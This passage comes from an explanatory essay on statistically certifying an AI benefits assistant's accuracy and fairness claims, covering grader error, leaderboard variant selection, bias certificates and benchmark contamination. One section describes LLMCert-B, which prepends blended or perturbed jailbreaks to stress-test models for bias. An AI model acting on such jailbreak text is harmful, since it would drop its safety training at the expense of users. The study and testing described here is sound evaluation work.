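All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Suppose the 2,000 items consist of 400 situations, each worded in five ways. An assistant that misunderstands the income rule for students will probably get all five versions of a student's question wrong, so the extra versions add little information. Statisticians estimate the effective number of items as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0.75, the effective number is 2,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 500. A score of 1,840 out of 2,000 then provides about as much evidence as 460 out of 500, so the assistant fails.

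Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that estimates the effect of such grouping from the results themselves. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Similarly, if the maker of the benefits assistant writes 1,000 questions in English and translates them all into Spanish, the test doesn't have 2,000 independent items. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula makes intervals too narrow when the test is small, so writing more situations is safer than correcting for too few.

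A maker that is short of items could also ask each of 500 questions four times and report 1,840 correct answers out of 2,000. Those 2,000 answers aren't independent either. The maker should average the four results for each question and treat the averages as 500 observations. Repeating the questions still helps, because it reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Asking each question four times then halves the variance of the score, so 500 questions asked four times give the same variance as 1,000 asked once. No amount of repetition in that example removes more than two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

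Some published error bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's error bars reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the error bars also covered the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

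McKinney and colleagues mention lowering the temperature as a way to reduce noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes what is being measured. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between one third and 1. The model scores 67% on average at normal temperature, but 75% at zero temperature, where it always picks the likelier answer. Miller's position makes more sense for a certificate. People will use the benefits assistant at a temperature of 0.3, so the certifier should test it at 0.3 and repeat the questions if the results are too noisy.

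### Errors by an AI grader

Having experts grade 2,000 written replies is expensive, so the maker will probably want to use a language model instead. Suppose this grader catches 70% of wrong replies and wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones. An assistant with a true accuracy of 89% then gets 0.70 × 11% + 0.01 × 89% = 8.6% of its replies marked wrong. It appears to score 91.4%, which is enough to pass on 2,000 items. Adding more items would only make the certifier more confident in this inflated score.

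*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction for this situation. Human experts and the AI grader both grade a small separate set of replies, and the certifier compares their grades to estimate the grader's two error rates. The certifier then converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of replies that the grader marks wrong. If the true failure rate were exactly at the 10% limit, this grader would mark 0.70 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 7.9% of replies wrong, so the assistant can pass only if the grader marks less than 7.9% of its replies wrong.

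It has to do better still, because the error rates are only estimates. Say the experts graded 440 replies and found 40 wrong, of which the grader caught 28, and 400 correct, of which it rejected 4. The margin for error is

1.645 × √(0.079 × 0.921 / 2,000 + 0.10² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.90² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 400) = 1.7 points.

The three terms under the root cover chance variation in the 2,000 AI grades and in the estimated shares of wrong replies that the grader catches and correct replies that it rejects. The limit falls to 6.2%. An assistant with a true accuracy of 92% would have 6.5% of its replies marked wrong on average, so it would fail more often than not, even with 2,000 items. Almost half of the variance comes from the 40 wrong replies, because 40 is too few to estimate precisely how often the grader misses a mistake.

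Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the AI grader is worth using. By their formula, this grader adds almost nothing to what the experts' 440 grades would show on their own. A grader that caught 90% of wrong replies would be a clear improvement. The limit would then be 8.4%, and the same assistant would have 8.1% of its replies marked wrong and pass slightly more often than not. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the correction kept false certification at about the 5% they had set, but it beat human grades alone only when the grader was good. Prediction-powered inference, which also combines human and AI grades, usually passed more of the models that deserved to pass, but Feng and colleagues' method has the advantage of showing what is wrong with the grader.

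The method treats the experts' grades as the truth, although experts disagree about some replies. It is also imprecise when failures are very rare, so it would be a poor choice for the deadline test. The grader may also make more mistakes in one language than the other, which matters for any claim about the gap between English and Spanish.

Messing looks at a different source of error, the choice of grader. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three AI graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements about particular items added another 16.7%. In this analysis and in one of political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. More data makes the problem worse. When a single AI grader with a single prompt compared pairs of replies, intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the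 time did so only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, because they kept narrowing around the result from that one grader.

That simulation used the average over three graders and five prompts as the "right value", not a human verdict. Averaging over several graders therefore can't replace comparing them with experts, since all three might overlook the same missing exception. Messing acknowledges that determining which grader is correct requires outside evidence. For the benefits assistant, it would be sensible to run a small pilot with several graders, choose the best, and then estimate its error rates on new replies graded by experts. Feng and colleagues warn that using the same replies for both steps makes false certification more likely.

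The pilot also shows where to spend money. On the safety items, using three graders and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a far larger design at 120 times the cost cut it by only another 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of an AI grader, most of the variance came from the items, so it makes sense to spend on more questions there.

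### Testing many versions and reporting the best

Even a large and well-graded test can mislead if the maker runs it many times and reports only the best result. Suppose the maker writes ten variants of the standing instructions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.34 points, and the highest of ten independent scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 92% even though no variant is better than another. If all ten variants answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

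Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several private variants there and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

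How much testing several variants inflates a score is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures from its simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread of the simulated scores is arbitrary. It puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also denies favouring anyone, saying its policy lets any developer test as many variants as the system has room for.

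Messing's later calculations support the company's position on the size of the effect. Picking the best of 27 variants would add about 45 points with a median of only 163 comparisons per model. The projected gain falls to 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median for a new model on the live site.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the site, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena replied that the error bars of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who reports the best of many results benefits from that noise. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

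The company's better argument is that new votes keep coming in after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky start soon fades. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A private test set gets no new votes, so if the benefits assistant gets its 92% through luck, that score stays on the certificate until somebody runs another test.

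Choosing the best of several variants is a normal part of development, and the certifier need not forbid it. The maker can compare as many as it likes on its own questions, pick one, and have the certifier test it once on questions not used to choose it. If it fails and the maker submits a new version, the certificate should include the number of attempts. An assistant that is just under 90% accurate has about a 4% chance of passing a 500-item test, but with ten independent attempts its chance of passing at least once is about one in three. Singh and colleagues want similar rules for the leaderboard, with a public limit on the number of private variants, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing bad scores.

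### Writing the claim as a program

A claim in ordinary language can be ambiguous about what counts as "questions about benefits". *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such claims as short programs. The programmer describes the possible situations as a graph, a set of points with links between related ones. The program then picks parts of the graph at random, inserts them into sentence templates to make prompts, sends these to the model and checks each reply. Because it draws every prompt independently from the same distribution, the Clopper-Pearson formula applies to the results.

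In one example, Chaudhary and colleagues test whether a model stays safe throughout a conversation. They use a graph in which each point is a question meant to provoke a harmful reply, and links connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph forms a conversation that flows naturally, and the model fails if it gives a harmful reply at any step. In other tests, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Qwen-VL, a model that handles images, gave safe driving advice for right turns in the rain at most 10% of the time.

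For the benefits assistant, the points could be types of household, changes in income, benefits and languages. The program might combine a single parent, a new part-time job and housing support into a question in Spanish, and work out the correct answer from the official rules. The certifier could then generate 2,000 new questions for every test. The certifier could also settle disputes about the scope of the claim by reading the program, which contains details such as the exact share of questions about appeals.

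But the guarantee covers only the questions the program can generate. People who have just lost a job don't phrase their questions like the templates, and they may ask about situations missing from the graph. Even if the interval on generated questions is 91% to 93%, the assistant could score 85% on real ones. The program's check on each reply can also be wrong, and if it relies on an AI grader, the certifier still needs the experts' grades. Before relying on such a program, the certifier should test the assistant on a random sample of the office's real questions and compare that score with the one on generated questions.

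## Certifying a claim of fairness between groups

The maker of the benefits assistant also claims that the share of correct answers differs by no more than 3 percentage points between English and Spanish. This claim needs its own test because the overall score can be high even when the difference is large. If 85% of questions come in English, an assistant that gets 93% of those right but only 75% of the Spanish ones still scores 90.3% overall. The difference in a measured rate between two groups of people is called the group gap, and the maker and the certifier have to agree on which rate to compare before testing it.

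### What "fair" can mean

People who call an AI system fair usually have one of these in mind:

- **Equal accuracy:** the system is right equally often for each group.
- **Equal selection rates:** the system gives a favourable result, such as "you qualify", to the same share of each group.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** the answer stays the same when only the group named in the prompt changes, for example from "single mother" to "single father".

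A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose 60% of the English speakers who ask about a benefit qualify for it, but only 40% of the Spanish speakers do, because a charity has already helped the Spanish speakers who most clearly qualify to apply. A perfect assistant would be equally accurate for both groups, but its selection rates would differ because it would tell 60% of one group and 40% of the other that they qualify. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to give a wrong answer to one person in ten in both groups, or one in five in one of them.

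Groups can also suffer unequal harm when accuracy is equal. An assistant might be 92% accurate in both English and Spanish, but its errors in English might mostly be telling people they qualify for a benefit when they don't, and its errors in Spanish mostly telling people they don't qualify when they do. The English speakers then waste an afternoon on an application that will fail, while the Spanish speakers lose money they were entitled to. In face recognition, the gap between groups can be much larger for one kind of error than for the other. In 2019 NIST reported that false positives, where the software matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negatives, where it fails to match two photos of the same person, often varied by factors below 3.

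An assistant that ignored the words "mother" and "father" would pass a test of counterfactual fairness that swaps those words, even if it did badly on questions about child support, which single mothers may ask more often.

Equal accuracy suits the benefits assistant because official rules determine the right answer. Selection rates are more useful in hiring, where there is no established right answer about who deserved the job. A counterfactual test suits open-ended replies, where the concern may be a condescending tone.

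### How many questions a gap claim needs

Suppose the certifier runs a separate test of the gap with 1,000 questions in each language, and the assistant gets 92% right in English and 90% in Spanish. The measured gap of 2 points looks like a pass. But chance affects both scores, so the gap is less certain than either of them. Its standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 1.28 points.

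The 95% interval for the gap is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.28, or about −0.5 to 4.5 points. The true gap could be zero, but it could also be 4 points, so the test doesn't show that the gap is within the 3-point limit.

The maker has to show that any difference between the languages is within the limit, so the certifier should require the whole interval to lie between −3 and 3. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. It isn't enough for the interval to include zero, which means only that the test found no significant difference. A test with 50 questions per language would hardly ever find one, however careless the translation.

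Even an assistant with 92% accuracy in both languages will seldom have a measured gap of exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the certifier has to leave room for a measured gap of 1.28 standard errors in either direction, plus 1.96 standard errors for the interval. The 3 points must therefore cover 3.24 standard errors, which gives

n = 3.24² × 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.03² ≈ 1,700 questions per language.

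With only 1,000 per language, this perfectly even-handed assistant would pass 39% of the time. If there is a small true gap, the test has to be much larger.

| True accuracy in English and Spanish | True gap | Questions per language for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 92% and 92% | 0 points | 1,700 |
| 92% and 91% | 1 point | 3,100 |
| 92% and 90% | 2 points | 12,800 |

An assistant in the last row meets the claim, but proving it would probably cost more than improving the Spanish answers. The maker could instead claim a 5-point limit, which would take about 1,400 questions per language to prove.

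Asking the same questions in both languages makes the comparison more precise, because a hard situation tends to lower both scores together. Translated copies add little to a test of overall accuracy. Suppose that out of 1,000 situations the assistant fails 50 in both languages, 30 only in English and 50 only in Spanish. The scores are again 92% and 90%, but only the 80 situations with different results contribute to the uncertainty about the gap. The standard error falls to about √80 / 1,000, or 0.89 points, and the interval runs from about 0.25 to 3.75. This still doesn't establish that the gap is within the limit, but it does show that the assistant handles the Spanish versions worse. If there were no true gap and 8% of situations still had different results, about 930 situations would give an 80% chance of passing.

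But translated questions show only whether the assistant treats the same question alike in both languages. They miss any gap that arises because Spanish speakers ask about appeals more often, so the claim should state whether it is about the gap on translated questions or on real ones. The gap on real questions is closer to what the benefits office cares about, but it can change after release simply because different people start using the assistant.

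An AI grader can hide a gap between groups if its error rates differ between them. For example, a grader might catch 90% of wrong replies in English but only 60% in Spanish, and wrongly reject 1% of correct replies in both. If the true accuracy is 92% in English and 88% in Spanish, the grader marks 8.1% of replies wrong in each language, which hides the 4-point gap. The certifier therefore has to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each language, using experts who read both.

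### LLMCert-B and prompts that differ only in the group

For open-ended replies, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, offer a statistical certificate called LLMCert-B. Like Lumos, it draws prompts at random from a defined distribution and puts a confidence interval on the result. It works in four steps:

1. The certifier writes a counterfactual prompt set, meaning two or more prompts that are identical except for a word naming a group. The word must be irrelevant to the request. A question about preparing to become a parent would not count, because different answers for men and women may be appropriate.
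2. A program draws a piece of text at random and puts it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. The model answers each prompt separately. A bias detector compares the replies and marks the whole set as biased or unbiased.
4. After 50 draws, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives a 95% interval for the probability that the model's replies to such a set are unbiased.

The certificate covers the distribution in the second step. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three distributions. The first consists of random strings. The second blends known jailbreaks, texts people write to get around a model's safety training. The third adds a little noise to the internal numerical form of a jailbreak, which is possible only with open models. The prompts came from two existing collections. One supplied 250 sentences about professions, each to be completed for a man and for a woman. The other supplied 48 stereotypes,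 each worded for Black people and for white people.

Random strings had little effect on the gender prompts, but the jailbreaks had a large effect on some models. The table gives the percentage of unbiased results, with the average certified limits as ranges.

| Model | Gender, no added text | Gender, blended jailbreaks | Gender, noisy jailbreaks | Race, blended jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
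| Vicuna 7B | 99.9 | 90–99 | 73–89 | 92–100 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.7 | 93–100 | 92–100 | 92–100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 | 92–100 | 93–100 | 92–100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8 | 91–100 | 93–100 | 93–100 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 22–42 | 30–52 | 85–99 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 60–83 | not possible | 73–93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 44–67 | not possible | 66–88 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 80–96 | not possible | 93–100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 92–100 | not possible | 93–100 |

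These models are long out of date, but the results are a good argument for the method. GPT-4 was unbiased 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak unaltered, so a test using only that text would have found almost no bias. Random variations on the jailbreak lowered the certified range to 80–96%. Larger models were not consistently less biased than smaller ones.

A range of 93–100% is the best any model can achieve. If all 50 draws are unbiased, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%, so the certificate can't rule out a biased result in one case out of 14. The researchers chose 50 because further draws made little difference to the average limits in a trial on Mistral 7B. A certifier who wanted a lower limit of 99% would need about 370 draws, all of them unbiased.

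The certificate also depends on the bias detector, which agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases on the gender prompts. The interval accounts for chance in the random draws but not for the detector's mistakes, so the true rate could lie well outside it. Refusals count as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, and several of the good results come from models that mostly declined to answer. The 95% confidence applies to each certificate, which covers one prompt set, and not to the table's average of 250 certificates. The program draws text at random, so the result describes typical draws, not the worst one, which a determined attacker would look for.

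Jailbreaks are mostly irrelevant to the benefits assistant, since few people asking about housing support try to trick it into insulting them. Chaudhary and colleagues encourage developers to use prompts from their own field. The certifier could instead sample ordinary openings, such as a greeting or a few sentences about the household, and check whether single mothers and single fathers get equally helpful replies. It should report refusals separately.

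### Formal certificates for small models

LLMCert-B estimates how often a model behaves well. A formal certificate instead proves that none of a defined set of changes to the input can change the model's output. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) produce such certificates for small models that classify sentences rather than write text.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. Chen and colleagues first train these points so that gendered words such as "male" and "female" lie very close together. For each test sentence, they then put a small box around every word's point and calculate a region that must contain every output the model could produce from inside the boxes. If the whole region gives the same prediction, no substitution within the boxes can alter it. They search for the largest boxes that meet this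 condition, and certify the sentence if those boxes include all the related gender words.

The models used descriptions based on 1994 US census data to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. A model with 8 layers got 88% of predictions right and received certificates for 90% of 50 sentences. A model with 10 layers was equally accurate but received certificates for only 12%. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the larger model is unfair or just harder to verify, because the calculated region includes outputs that the model would never produce, and this excess tends to grow with every layer. They describe the 50 sentences as held-out data in one place and as drawn from the training set in another, so it is unclear how well the 90% would hold for new sentences.

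Within its scope, a formal certificate is much stronger than a statistical one because it has no 5% chance of error and doesn't depend on a bias detector. But the certifier needs the model's parameters, and the method already has difficulty with 10 layers, so it can't yet be used on the model behind a benefits assistant. The proof also covers only the gender words, so the model could still predict lower incomes for women because of their occupations or working hours.

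### Separating bias from sensitivity to wording

Counterfactual tests can also make a model look biased when it is only sensitive to wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender in 919 questions led DeepSeek-R1 to change its answer in 14.9% of them, but paraphrasing a sentence without changing the gender led it to change its answer in 14.1%. Most of the apparent effect of gender could therefore be an effect of changing any words at all.

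They argue that every counterfactual test needs a baseline of harmless paraphrases that alter about as many words as the change of group does. When they paraphrased 5% of the text, a small Llama model changed about 6% of its answers on one medical question, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. Comparing a one-word change of group with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make a biased model look unbiased.

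Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark whose developers had reported that gender and writing style affected models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against the paraphrase baseline. All five involved emotional language and the smaller of the two models, and none involved gender. Measuring the randomness in a model's answers by repeating the same question was not an adequate substitute for the paraphrase baseline. Of 24 combinations of change, task and model, 14 showed an effect that exceeded this randomness, but in 12 of those 14 the effect did not exceed that of paraphrasing.

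Some bias is still detectable against the paraphrasing baseline. In a test with short biographies of professors and nurses, changing a man to a woman consistently shifted two Qwen models towards "nurse", but rarely changed their final answer. For the larger model, changing the gender altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yang and colleagues detected the bias mainly from the answer probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't disclose.

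The argument is a convincing warning against falsely accusing a model of bias, but a certifier must show that any bias is small. Failing to find an effect in 100 medical cases doesn't show that there is none, and Yang and colleagues caution against reading their null results that way. Their paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and hide some real bias. Even for the 919 exam questions, treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% interval of about −2.4 to 4.0 points for the excess, so a claim that gender adds no more than 3 points would fail, as the claim about English and Spanish did.

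A benefits office should also worry about the 14.1%. If the assistant changes its advice whenever someone rephrases a question, it is giving many people wrong answers, even though it isn't discriminating against anybody. The certifier should report both the rate of changes under paraphrasing, as a measure of reliability, and the excess, as a measure of fairness.

### Bias audits in New York City and India's standard

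Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use automated tools in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one race or gender category divided by the rate for the category with the highest rate. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 35% of women for interview, the ratio for women is 0.70. US employment regulators have long used a ratio below 0.80 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The ratio does not measure accuracy, so a tool that chose candidates by lottery would score close to 1. *Null Compliance* (2024) also notes that the audits cover only this kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

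The law does not require an employer to do anything if the audit finds a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The rules also leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit of the tool alone could therefore find an excellent ratio even if recruiters reject most of the women the tool recommends.

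Few employers have published anything. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. Of these, 267 had open jobs covered by the city's law, and the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, but outsiders can't tell which. Most of the published audits met the 0.80 rule of thumb, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general. An employer with a bad result can decide the law doesn't apply to it and publish nothing.

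The city has done little to check. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

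The main weakness of the New York law is that a missing audit is ambiguous. The buyer of a benefits assistant can avoid this problem by making a fairness certificate a condition of the purchase, so that a vendor without an audit doesn't get the contract.

India has a more detailed procedure but no established certificate yet. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a voluntary fairness standard that the country's Telecommunication Engineering Centre published in 2023. The developer fills in a questionnaire about the risk of bias, sets thresholds for what counts as unfair, and then tests the system against them. The standard covers only supervised learning on tabular data, such as a model that approves loans from a spreadsheet, though work is under way to extend it to language models. The government is also funding a testing tool called Nishpaksh, and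 there are proposals for universities to act as independent laboratories. Agarwal works for the government department responsible for telecommunications, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

The Indian standard combines several fairness measures into a single Fairness Score. This makes systems easy to compare, but a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another. A certificate should instead report each measure separately, because the measures can conflict even for a perfect system.

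### The claim of "zero gender or racial bias"

A company that claims its product is fair without saying which kind of fairness it means may have to prove every kind. The Californian company IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, accused it of making false or unsupported claims. The company had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images.

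The commissioners voted unanimously for the case, but Ferguson (2024) wrote separately about the word "bias" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He noted that the software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race, but denied that equal error rates are the only or best definition of being unbiased. The definition could instead depend, for example, on what the developer intended or how carefully it tried to avoid disparities. In his view, IntelliVision was free to choose a definition and state it. Because it didn't, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of "zero bias", including equal error rates.

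IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it for 20 years from claiming that its face recognition is accurate or unbiased unless it has "competent and reliable testing", which qualified people must conduct objectively with methods that experts accept. It must keep records of the methods, the results, the number of images and of different people, and any demographic information collected. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts the results. A certifier would do well to require the same records, especially the contradictory evidence, because a maker has an incentive to leave out unfavourable tests.

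The order binds only one company, but its principle may apply to others. Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads the statement as treating a company's general promotion of its AI as an implied promise that the answers are free of ideological bias. Moriarty, who advised Ferguson's predecessor, criticizes the statement but thinks it gives the agency a basis for aggressive enforcement against implied claims.

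Printing "our assistant is fair to Spanish speakers" on a certificate is risky. The maker can prove that "accuracy on test set C differs by at most 3 points between English and Spanish," although this claim is less attractive.

### Whether a benchmark can measure fairness at all

Some researchers think that even a precise claim of this kind is based on the wrong measurement. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues argue that fairness depends on the setting in which people use a model, and that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that setting. One of their examples is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English. In a courtroom, those mistakes can enter the official record and affect a verdict. An error rate measured in the laboratory doesn't include that harm.

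They therefore oppose universal thresholds, such as a rule that selection rates must be within 80% of each other, and propose duties to collect and share information instead. Companies that supply models would disclose whom they supply. Companies that build products on those models would share information about their users and evaluate the model's outputs and the effects on individual decisions and on society.

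This objection is strong against certifying a general-purpose model as fair, but much weaker against certifying one product with a stated use, such as the benefits assistant. Disclosure is also a doubtful replacement for a threshold. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, though they cite public audits that led companies to change or suspend their systems. New York's experience suggests that such audits may be exceptions when nobody has to act on the results.

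But they are right that equal accuracy doesn't ensure equal outcomes, even in the benefits case. Suppose staff at the office correct the mistakes they notice in the assistant's answers, but few of them read Spanish. Even if the assistant were 92% accurate in both languages, Spanish speakers would act on more wrong answers. A test of the assistant alone can't detect this. The certifier could have experts grade the advice people receive in each language, after staff corrections, and apply the 3-point limit to that as well.

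## Checking whether the test was in the training data

A test with enough items, a good grader and a precise claim can still give an inflated score if the model has already seen the answers. Suppose the benefits assistant would get 85% of new questions right, but 40% of the test items were in its model's training data, and it answers all of those correctly. It would score 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 85% = 91%, above the 90% threshold.

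Requiring 95% confidence doesn't solve this. On 2,000 items, the assistant needs 1,823 correct answers to pass. The leak raises its chance of passing from practically zero to about 42%. If 45% of the items had leaked, the chance would be about 85%. A larger test makes the problem worse, as it does with a poor AI grader. With 5,000 items and a 40% leak, the assistant would pass about 75% of the time.

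In general, a leak adds L × (1 − a) to the score, where L is the share of items leaked and a is the accuracy on new questions. Weak models therefore gain more than strong ones. A 40% leak adds 6 points at 85% accuracy but 2 points at 95%. A leak can also hide a gap between groups. If the assistant's true accuracy is 90% in English and 80% in Spanish, and 40% of the Spanish items leak, the scores will be 90% and 88%.

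### How test items reach a model

The simplest way for a test to enter training data is for a developer to collect a web page that contains an exact copy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several other ways, including blog posts and teaching materials that retell a problem with its solution, question-and-answer collections used in later training, and deliberate inclusion to raise a leaderboard score. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even restricted benchmarks can leak through distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

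Running a test on a commercial model can leak it, because the provider may collect the questions and train on them. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that companies have a strong incentive to study what users send to their models and to retrain where the models do badly. *AusClinBench* blocked data collection by providers for 25 of its 28 models, but tested the other three through a subscription that didn't offer this control.

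A developer can repeatedly tune a system to a test without training the model. Suppose the maker of the benefits assistant runs a public test every week, reads the failures and adds a line to the standing instructions for each one. After twenty rounds, the instructions contain much of the answer key, although the checkpoint has never changed. This is worse than picking the best of many variants by score, because the maker is responding to individual test items.

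*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by which safeguard each one gets past. The examples in the table are for the benefits assistant.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Gets past | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, copied, paraphrased or translated | A forum post repeats a test question with its answer | No safeguard | Keep the items private |
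| Derivative | The document behind the item | A published appeal decision that the item retells | Private items | Trace sources; combine several in one item |
| Temporal | A later outcome | The result of an appeal that the item asks the model to predict | Tracing sources | Use outcomes still unknown at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern of the items | Thousands of practice questions with the same template | Newly written items | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details |
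| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The search tool returns a page with the answer key | Every safeguard on training data | Isolate the test; review its logs |

A private test set therefore prevents only direct contamination. However, not everything in the table is a problem for every claim. Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score by some means other than the claimed ability. The benefits assistant is supposed to know the official rules, so it's fine if they were in its training data. Exposure to a published appeal decision counts as contamination, because the model could remember the ruling without being able to apply the rule to another person's case.

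They also propose a disclosure form on which evaluators mark each type as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. They audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports and found that none addressed all five types and only 5% fully reported their controls for direct contamination. The two outside coders often disagreed, particularly about whether acquired contamination applied, so a certifier who adopts the form should define that entry carefully. A maker who licenses its model from another company can honestly answer "unknown", in which case the certifier should question that company or write new items.

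### Searching the training data for the test

The most direct check is to search the training data for pieces of the test, such as any run of 13 words from an item. Sainz and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of the benchmark found there. The search requires access to the training data, which most developers keep secret. For the benefits assistant, the certifier would have to ask the model's developer to run the search, and giving the developer the items would expose them.

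Text search can overstate contamination, because a matching page may contain the question without the answer. It can also miss paraphrased items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model performed as well as GPT-4 after training on rephrased test items, which get past standard text filters. A language model can search for rephrased items, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this is expensive and only as good as the model doing the search.

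*BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for test questions, assuming that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. On its validation items, this was significantly more accurate than searching public training collections for exact matches. Anyone can run the search, but finding a question online doesn't show that a particular model trained on that page.

### Order and likelihood tests

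If the training data are secret, evaluators can look for traces in the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and text it has trained on tends to get higher probabilities. An order test compares the probability of the whole test set in its published order with its probability in, say, 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw the set, that order has only a 1% chance of ranking first. The order test won't detect training on the test items if the developer shuffled them first or if they leaked one at a time.

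A likelihood test compares the probabilities a model gives to items, rather than to different orders of the items. A high probability for one item is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because easy sentences get high probabilities even when they weren't in the training data. LLM Dataset Inference therefore compares a whole suspect set with a similar set that the model was not trained on. Order and likelihood tests both need the model's probabilities, which many providers no longer disclose.

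The record of these methods on benchmarks is poor. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them, mostly on models whose training data are known. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, or 60%, when tossing a coin would get about half right. The three methods fail for different reasons:

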